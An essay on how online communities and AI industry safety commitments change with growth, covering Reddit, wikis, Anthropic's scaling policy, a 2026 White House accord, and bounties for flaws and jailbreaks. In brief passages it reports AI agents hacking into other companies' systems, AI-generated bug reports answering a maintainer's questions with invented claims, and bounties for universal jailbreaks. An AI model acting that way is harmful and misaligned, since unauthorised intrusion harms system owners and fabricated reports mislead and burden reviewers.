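Some leaders did trace particular rules to growth. A wiki that documented fashion trends banned articles about people's own personal styles after newcomers began writing them. The leader of a server for musicians restricted self-promotion because he feared that advertisements would crowd out conversation. Another server had almost never opened its registration to the public, and its leader had not needed to change the rules. But decline also led some moderators to reconsider their rules. When a television series ended and its Reddit group emptied, the moderators discussed allowing jokes and fan fiction.

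These accounts suggest that growth causes some rule-making, beyond what founders copy at the start. Age may matter as well. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) sorts the rules of Reddit communities between 2011 and 2023 into seven types of regime. A typical community switched type only once or twice, and older ones went longer without switching. That fits the hardening of Wikipedia's policies, although older communities have also had more time for a long stretch without a switch to occur.

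### What happens after a sudden surge?

Something close to an experiment took place on Reddit in 2013 and 2014, when the site's staff added NoSleep and several other communities to the default list, the groups to which every new user was automatically subscribed.

The NoSleep members Kiene and colleagues interviewed credited the community's survival to its moderators, ordinary members and software, and described no large departure of writers or moderators. However, four of the 12 interviewees were moderators partly judging their own work, and the researchers offered these explanations only as propositions for others to test. They also warned that measures that prevent a short-term disaster may deter newcomers later and be hard to undo, and Wikipedia's experience suggests that this risk is real.

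Lin, Salehi and colleagues (*Better When It Was Smaller?*, 2017) checked whether NoSleep was unusual by analysing 45.7 million comments from ten communities that Reddit had added to the list, including NoSleep. Reddit's staff chose the date, so a change that began then probably came from the influx and not from whatever had already made the group popular. They compared the 12 months before a community joined the list with a six-month transition and the 12 months after it.

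1. The average score of a comment, meaning its votes in favour minus its votes against, fell by about 0.35 points during the transition. It then rose to about 0.30 points above its old level.
2. The share of comments containing complaints such as "stupid post" fell slightly and stayed lower.
3. The mix of topics in each group did not move closer to that of Reddit as a whole.
4. Commenters crowded onto a smaller share of the posts.

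Groups also had higher scores in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments, about 10% or more.

The recovery in scores is weak evidence that comments got better. More readers cast more votes, which can raise a comment's score even if it is no better. Lin and colleagues did not separate newcomers from veterans, and they acknowledge that newcomers may have outvoted dissatisfied veterans. Scores also rose steadily on Facepalm, a similar community that Reddit had not added to the list, so part of the increase may have been site-wide. But Facepalm had no dip, which supports the view that the influx caused the dip in the other communities. The study is good evidence that the ten communities did not collapse, but only weak evidence that they improved.

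Subscriber figures also overstate the influx. NoSleep had 7.8 million subscribers by October 2016, but most of them had not chosen to join. The number of monthly commenters there jumped at first but grew by only about 8% over the following year. In three of the ten groups, including NoSleep, the number of active members levelled off or shrank soon after the jump.

Lin and colleagues offer a simple model of this levelling off:

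active members next month = (1 − p) × active members now + c

where p is the share who leave each month and c is the number who arrive. The group stops growing when arrivals equal departures, at c / p members. Suppose 20% leave each month and 2,000 arrive, so the group settles at 10,000. If arrivals triple to 6,000, it grows towards 30,000 and stops.

The model can also explain a temporary dip, although its inventors did not use it for that. Before the change, newcomers make up 20% of active members each month. In the first month afterwards, 8,000 old members remain and 6,000 people arrive, so newcomers make up 43%. Their share falls to about 24% after six months and 21% after a year, because many earlier arrivals have stayed and now count as experienced. The group ends up three times as large, with almost the same share of newcomers. The dip is temporary only if arrivals stop accelerating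 and newcomers stay as readily as veterans do. If arrivals keep multiplying, the share stays high, which is what people feared had happened to Usenet in the 1990s.

*Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of a Reddit group critical of modern employment, cites research by Chan and colleagues showing that sudden spikes in growth disrupt small communities more than large ones. Lin and colleagues found that adding a given number of members changed the pattern of attention most in small groups. Newcomers' reasons for joining matter too. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) follows a Reddit group before and after the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein made it far more visible. People who joined around the time of his arrest came to write much like the established members, but those who joined after his death did not, even though the group's own language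 hardly changed.

A community can also get worse at its job while its votes and vocabulary hold steady. Stack Exchange is a network of sites where volunteers answer questions on subjects from computing to cooking. According to *The Size Conundrum* (2017), most of these sites produce fewer answers per question as they grow, especially above about 500 active participants a month. Only five improved strongly with size, including one for theoretical computer scientists. The general pattern fits the prediction, drawn from Olson's theory, that growing communities run short of people willing to look after them, since asking a question benefits the asker while answering one mostly benefits someone else.

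### Does power concentrate as communities grow?

Shaw and Hill tested Michels's iron law of oligarchy on wikis at Wikia, the host that TeBlunthuis and colleagues later used to study why wikis lose editors. They took the top 1% of 76,473 wikis by number of contributors and dropped those with faulty data, which left 683. The median wiki had seven administrators. Wiki software doesn't limit the number of administrators and appointing one is free, so a community that wanted to share power could easily do it.

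Shaw and Hill checked whether each wiki appointed a new administrator in each week of its history. This happened in only 2% of weeks. Each time the number of contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of an appointment fell by 19%, after adjusting for the wiki's age, its activity and how many administrators it already had. A tenfold increase lowers the odds by about 38%. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, kept gaining contributors until the data ended in 2010, but it had appointed no new administrator since late 2005.

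Their other two tests gave much smaller effects. As wikis grew, administrators did more of the editing on policy pages and reversed more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill write that a 1% increase in contributors was associated with a 3% increase in the first and a 5% increase in the second, but their coefficients imply figures about a hundred times smaller. By those coefficients, a wiki with ten times as many contributors would see increases of roughly 6% and 11%. Shaw and Hill call the effects close to flat over much of the range and say that members might not notice a shift of this size.

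The study therefore supports part of Michels's claim. Large wikis became slower to admit people to formal power, but it is less clear that those in power used it against everyone else. A wiki with capable administrators and good software may not need many more of them. The rule also has exceptions. Shaw and Hill found some wikis that looked more democratic than others, and Debian kept replacing its leaders while it grew.

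### How far do these studies isolate numbers?

Reddit's default list comes closest to a test of growth alone. It sent a crowd to each community without offering anyone money for posting, and members used the same kind of disposable account before and after. But it did make joining easier, because new users no longer had to find a group and subscribe to it. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of more people and easier joining, with money and identity roughly constant. The communities had a few difficult months and a lasting concentration of attention. In terms of the inequality g < q × S, the crowd probably lowered q, the chance of catching an offender, but g, the gain from breaking the rules, stayed small on NoSleep.

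All the wikis in the Wikia study used the same software and had unpaid contributors, and the researchers followed each wiki over time, so they could separate its size from its age. The finding about administrators is reasonable evidence that having more contributors can by itself slow the sharing of power, although something that attracts contributors, such as a hit television series, might also change how a wiki runs itself. The comparison by Frey and colleagues does the least to isolate the effect of size, because large and small communities also differ in subject, founders and much else.

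None of these studies covers a community where the stakes rose sharply, so they don't test what happened to prediction markets or cryptocurrency. Their mild results also don't show that either would have coped with the crowd if the stakes had stayed low. Iowa's capped election markets are better evidence on that question, but they are a single case.

When a community faces growth and commercial pressure at the same time, even its members struggle to separate the two. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, opened a World Cup channel in June 2026, and many users believed that it wanted to attract men. *Making Sense of Audience Change* analyses 262 of their comments, which attributed the change to the company's wish for a larger audience and more revenue. Nobody measured whether more men had joined. Users who blamed the recommendation software mostly suggested technical fixes, while those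 who blamed the newcomers more often wanted to correct or exclude them.

### What happened to the communities that died?

A researcher who studies only surviving communities can mistake the reason they survived for a result of their growth. Suppose that 100 communities suddenly become large, and that half of them already have detailed rules. If 40 of those 50 survive, and only 10 of the 50 without detailed rules do, a researcher who arrives later will see only the 50 survivors, 80% of which have detailed rules. Growth will seem to have led people to write the rules, although nobody wrote any in response to it. The researcher will also miss the fact that growth destroyed half of the communities.

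Most of these studies carry some version of this risk. Reddit's staff chose popular communities with broad appeal for the default list, so the ten that Lin and colleagues studied may already have been unusually sturdy. Shaw and Hill's wikis were the largest 1%. The 40 community leaders all ran groups that were still active and had rules. Frey and colleagues could identify 124 unofficial World of Warcraft servers, but only 45 had enough records to analyse.

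Their Reddit and Minecraft data are better in this respect because they include communities that had failed or never got going. In 52,990 of the Reddit communities, nearly four in five, nobody posted as many as five comments in the month they examined. But one month's activity cannot show whether a quiet community collapsed after a surge, faded slowly or never attracted anyone. To find out, researchers would have to follow a group of communities from the day they began to grow, including the ones that closed.

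Studies of growth also leave out communities that were content to stay small. *Why do people participate in small online communities?* (2021) describes interviews with members of such groups. A few wanted more members so there would be more to read, but others liked being able to read every post without sorting through spam. Some weren't worried about growth, because they expected their subject to attract only people who cared about it.

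## Do voluntary AI safety commitments weaken as more companies sign?

The Reddit groups and fan wikis had thousands of members and almost no money at stake, whereas only a couple of dozen companies have signed AI safety commitments and the leading ones stand to gain or lose billions of dollars.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. The companies promised to attack their own models to look for dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which could be stolen), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

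Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never took the lead would have promised almost nothing. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had already signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The others included Samsung, the French developer Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, and about a dozen of the twenty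 had published a framework by spring 2025.

### Do later signers care less?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight White House commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53.3%.

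| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), Amazon and Meta (66.7% each), Inflection (36.7%) | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The September companies scored between 36.7% and 53.3%. (Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 36.7%, but their averages work out only if it scored 50.0%.)

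A company's place at the frontier seems to matter more to its score than the date on which it signed, so the lower scores of later signers in the table may not mean that they cared less. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They average 74.4%, and each outscored every company outside the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the September average. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, so the company had largely stopped competing at the frontier by the time the researchers scored it, and its low score is weak evidence of how sincere it was.

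Forum membership earned some points directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence that a company shares information about risks. But only four indicators concern information sharing, and every company met one of them. Membership could therefore account for at most 10 of the 34 points that separate the forum's members from the other companies.

Some of the promises barely fit the later signers' businesses. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, among them Palantir, which mainly sells data-analysis software and has few valuable weights to steal. Apple also had only five months to publish anything, compared with 15 for the September signers.

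Commitments that didn't fit a company's products sometimes helped the later signers, though. Companies that don't generate images or sound got full marks on the four indicators for labelling such content, which were worth 13 percentage points. Cohere and Anthropic both mainly make text models. Without those indicators, Cohere would fall from 43% to 35% and Anthropic from 80% to 77%, widening the gap between them.

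A zero may also mean only that a company published nothing. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. This explanation is less convincing for bounties, which work only if outsiders know about them, and eight companies scored zero on those too. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise.

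Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' ordinary business was already closer to the promises. If so, the average fell because the White House admitted different kinds of companies, even if no company became less careful. The study scored each company once, so it can't show whether the July signers relaxed after others joined, or what any company would have done without signing.

The White House also set up no way to monitor the promises. In the inequality g < q × S, the chance of punishment, q, was low even though everyone knew who the signers were. Unlike forgers on Usenet, AI companies are easy to identify, but their conduct is hard to observe. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify them.

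### The promise to pause

The clearest case of a commitment weakening involves Anthropic, which signed in July 2023 and had the second-highest score. That September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

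The policy seems to have had some effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous questions and answers in order to comply, and it turned on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to adopting alone. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

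1. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended.
2. Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
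3. No company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), puts more weight on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

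This is a free-riding problem among a few large companies. Suppose that five companies lead the field, that a company loses 10 by pausing, and that each pause makes the world safer by an amount worth 3 to every company. If all five pause, each gains 15 and loses 10, so each is 5 better off. A company that pauses alone gains 3 and loses 10. If the other four pause, the fifth gets 12 by carrying on, compared with 5 by joining them. Olson's theory does not predict what a group of this size will do. In this example a lone pause still makes the world safer, but Anthropic thinks it might make the world less safe.

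If this reasoning is right, more signatures should strengthen a promise to pause, since each one leaves one fewer rival that might carry on. The promise weakens when capable rivals have not signed, or when nobody trusts their signatures. Revenue probably matters too. Anthropic doesn't list it among its reasons, but a pause would cost the company far more now than in 2023.

Critics of the change object that a company doesn't need to promise to be careful when being careful is easy. The original promise was valuable because it would hold even when rivals were close and stopping was difficult, and Anthropic dropped it for that situation. Some people may have joined the company, or opposed stricter laws, because they believed the promise.

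Anthropic responds that it could have technically kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. That is a reasonable defence, since a promise a company does not expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But Anthropic changed the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused.

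Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's (2026) page, updated on 2 December, still lists it as current. It keeps a narrow version of the pause. Anthropic will delay a model that could replace its research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. It admits it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold.

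If Anthropic relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose to justify going ahead, the policy also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the board's members, to approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's wider strategy as a "race to the top". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. This is his own account, but norms could plausibly spread this way among a few firms that hire from the same pool. It probably works best for practices that recruits can see and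 that cost little to copy, so it is probably less effective for a long pause, which is expensive. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company can evidently hold a model back without a binding promise to do so. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in training.

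*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much. It also describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. That criticism is part of S, the penalty for breaking a norm, and may have encouraged the delay.

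### Six companies and an outside audit

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord's four layers are controls on the most capable models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), adds that the auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems.

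Five of the six companies in the accord had signed the 2023 White House promises, and the sixth, SpaceX, owns xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments. The number of signatories fell from 16 at the White House and 20 at Seoul to six, while the demands grew. Nobody was required to check the 2023 promises, but the companies have now agreed to outside audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they must hire their auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

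The accord fits what Wang and colleagues recommended better than the 2023 promises did. This may not show that a smaller group can agree to stricter terms, because the pressure on the companies had also risen. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The smaller group also leaves gaps, since Amazon and Microsoft, which both scored well in Wang's study, did not sign, and neither did any of the foreign companies that signed in Seoul.

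The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its text uses the phrase "morally binding" but states no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but constitutions normally say who can act when somebody breaks them, as Debian's does. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

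If the companies break the accord, the president is best placed to punish them, since he signed it too. The Straits Times notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with him in 2025. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million. The companies may reasonably doubt that he would punish a breach, though the donations don't prove that he would overlook one.

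### Which promises became law?

Anthropic says voluntary frameworks like its own helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU, and GovAI agrees. The voluntary commitment that carried over most fully into those laws was to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

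New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for a written safety framework. Of the commitments that remain, the code also contains the one most similar to Anthropic's pause, because its signers agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in July 2025, must still meet the Act's requirements.

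These laws also cover companies that never promised anything. Wang and colleagues had to guess what a company's silence meant, but a company that has a duty to publish breaches it by staying silent. The laws set thresholds by computing power and revenue, so a firm that only builds products on other companies' models doesn't have to write a framework. This avoids the poor fit of the 2023 promises.

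The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets a company release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, so California's law must rely more on publicity and on employees who speak up. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of being fined that amount were above about 17%.

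Companies still write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. California requires a developer that makes an important change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly that when it dropped its pause promise in February, so the law would probably not have stopped it. Enforcement may also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since prosecutors could quote any specific sentence in a legally required framework. Anthropic keeps separate documents for these legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. It is unclear whether a court would treat the two as separate.

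The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy and challenge them in court. Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal one, which the accord allows for.

Amodei wants such a law to go beyond publishing plans. His proposals include mandatory testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and control over the pace at which the frontier advances. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its own promise, because a company that thinks it can't pause alone may be willing to pause if the law makes its rivals do so too. A limit on the pace might also help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, so its details would matter a great deal to companies trying to catch up.

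## Can bounties for flaws in AI systems be opened to everyone?

Bounties can involve far more strangers than the voluntary commitments do, because anyone with a computer can send in a report, and someone with an AI agent can send hundreds.

### When is a report worth sending?

A person who cares only about the money will send a report when

p × R > c

where p is the chance that the reviewers accept the report and pay for it, R is the reward, and c is the cost of finding the flaw and writing it up.

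Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for each real flaw. Ten skilled people each have a finding with a 50% chance of being real, and 1,000 others each have a hunch with a 0.5% chance. Reporting a finding earns $500 on average, and reporting a hunch earns $5. If writing a convincing report takes $50 worth of time, only the ten skilled people send one, and the reviewers find about five real flaws. If a chatbot cuts that to $1, all 1,010 people send one. The reviewers then find about ten real flaws, but at two hours a report they spend 2,020 hours instead of 20, or about 200 hours per real flaw instead of four.

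Nobody in this example has to lie. The effort of writing a report used to stop people from submitting hunches. The sender also ignores the two hours that reviewers spend, because somebody else pays for that time.

Cutting the reward may drive away careful researchers first, because they have the highest costs, while someone who spends $1 per report will continue until the reward is tiny. Charging for wrong reports is more selective. If reviewers take a $10 deposit with each report and return it when the flaw is real, someone submitting a hunch loses an average of $9.95 of the deposit, more than the $5 they can expect in rewards. A skilled finder loses an average of $5, against an expected reward of $500.

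### Seven reviewers at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data across networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. It confirmed 87 flaws, and their finders received over $100,000, or about $1,150 each.

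Curl's HackerOne profile lists much smaller figures, 82 resolved reports and $16,300, according to the technology news site The Stack. The two sums probably differ because the money came from different sources. The project had paid almost $17,000 from its own funds before the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate fund, took over the rewards.

For the first few years, poor reports were easy to dismiss. By about the start of 2024, the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described real security flaws and 77 described ordinary bugs or similar problems. By then, bad reports had begun to look more credible. In December 2023, Stenberg received one that was neatly written and proposed a fix. He read the code three times without finding the flaw, asked a series of questions that got only invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

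In 2025 the confirmed rate, the share of reports that describe a real flaw, fell below 5%. Reviewers now had to read more than 20 reports on average to find a real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that seven maintainers were getting only three or four reports a week. At that rate they would find a real flaw about once every six weeks. Checking a single report could take several of them hours or days, and Stenberg complained that the work was "hampering our will to live".

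*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes what the project tried. The project required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting AI use. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub.

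### After the money stopped

Reports dropped sharply in February, though Stenberg thought the change of site might be part of the reason. GitHub's reporting system was a poor fit for the project, partly because it had no way to publish rejected reports. Curl therefore returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

The number of reports then rose above its old level, and most reports were good. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the confirmed rate was back at 15–16% and a new report arrived every 20 hours on average. By late May, the volume was four to five times that of 2024.

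When asked why quality had risen, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had stopped paying and changed sites twice within a few weeks, so its own figures can't show that better tools caused the rise. But in what he calls an unscientific poll on Mastodon, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Better tools explain a change across so many projects more easily than curl's decision to stop paying does.

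Payment alone does not seem to explain the floods of reports. The largest flood came when curl paid nothing. A maintainer in the audience at Stenberg's February talk said that reports to the maintainer's own project had risen by 600%, although it had never offered a bounty. Paying did not always bring a flood either. HackerOne compared curl with similar open-source programmes that also paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volume stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply.

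Stenberg suspects money was a big part of the explanation in 2025, but he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others. Curl's fame may have mattered. He once called a confirmed flaw in curl a "feather in the hat" for a researcher, and that credit is part of R even when there is no cash payment. A little credit is enough reason to send a report that takes almost no effort to produce.

Better reports also gave the reviewers more work. A wrong report needs only a refutation, but a real flaw needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a public advisory. With a report every 20 hours and a confirmed rate of 15%, the maintainers had more than one real flaw to handle each week, about seven times as many as in September 2025. They also can't just ignore the minor ones, because if curl refuses to list a real flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the reporter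 can appeal and somebody else may list it.

The maintainers refused all reports throughout July. They kept supporting paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Reports resumed in August, and in one stretch of October about ten arrived each day. At four hours each, they would take 280 hours a week, or a full working week for each of the seven people on the 2025 team.

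Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He hopes that outsiders will share the work.

Some of curl's reports now come from the AI company Anthropic, whose OSS Scanner searches important open-source projects for flaws. The scanner found curl's most serious flaw since 2023, and on 5 November it sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five, or 11%, which is below the average for 2026. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems in the code. Curl had also begun to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The confirmed rate therefore depends on how strict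 the reviewers are as well as on how good the reports are, which makes it a poor basis for comparing programmes.

### A prize for ideas

AI safety's best-known early prize avoided this problem, probably because its entries took a lot of work to write. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on how to train an AI to report what it knows, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong, although the AI may know the diamond is gone.

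The center's researchers, including its founder, Paul Christiano, judged the 197 proposals they received, largely by looking for a case in which each one would fail. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

That is an average of about $1,400 per proposal, more than curl paid for a confirmed flaw. The judges could still read everything, because few people knew the subject and no chatbot of the time could write a plausible entry. Today somebody could have an AI agent write 197 proposals overnight. They would also be harder to check than curl's reports, because a maintainer can often run a program to see whether a flaw is real, but a proposal of this kind is an argument, and only an expert can find the error in it.

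### Bounties for beating a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to give answers that its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Universal jailbreaks are easier to check than research ideas, because the developer can set a fixed list of questions and see whether the model answers them all.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic paid bounties for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu had no comparable programme. OpenAI now also pays for universal jailbreaks, through one of its three programmes.

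| Programme | Who may enter | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | The public | Ordinary security flaws in its products | $172,000, including bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | The public | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers | $50,000 |
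| Anthropic safeguards bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers | $35,000 |

Quinn reported the figure for the safety bounty on the news site Digit when the bounty launched in March 2026. The figure for Anthropic comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Anthropic's maximum reward has more than doubled since August 2024, when it was $15,000. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* said then that entry would be by invitation at first and that Anthropic planned to widen it. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 but kept the invitations, "so we can respond to submissions with timely feedback". According to the forum post, Anthropic still selects participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

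OpenAI has also kept its biology bounty closed. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all of the programme's five questions. OpenAI invited trusted testers and considered applications from others. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July OpenAI (2026) replaced this temporary contest with a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

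Paying only the first winner limits what the company spends, but it weakens each person's incentive as more people enter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants in the first test of the company's new safeguards spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each. If 183 equally able people competed for a single $25,000 prize, and one of them was sure to win, each could expect about $137, or less than $9 an hour for 16 hours' work. Opening such a contest to thousands of people would leave each of them with almost no financial reason to try hard. OpenAI's July announcement no longer limits the reward to the first success.

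### Would open entry find more?

Anthropic has tried open entry once, for a week in February 2025, when it put a protected version of its model online and let the public attack it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams earned a total of $55,000. Their successes included a universal jailbreak. None of the 183 people in an earlier, invited group had found one.

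This is weak evidence for open entry. The invited group attacked a prototype that was harder to beat because it also refused many harmless questions. The public challenge shows that a company can handle a large crowd, but the company would need software to do the first check, because reading 300,000 chats at a minute each would take a person 5,000 hours.

Open entry also reaches people who would never pass an application. Stenberg says most reports to curl come from people who have never sent the project anything before, many of whom use pseudonyms. He doesn't say how many of the confirmed flaws came from such people, so selecting researchers by their record might have made curl miss many of those flaws or very few. Criminals and terrorists don't need a company's approval to misuse an AI system, and a group the company picks for similar experience may miss what an unusual outsider would try.

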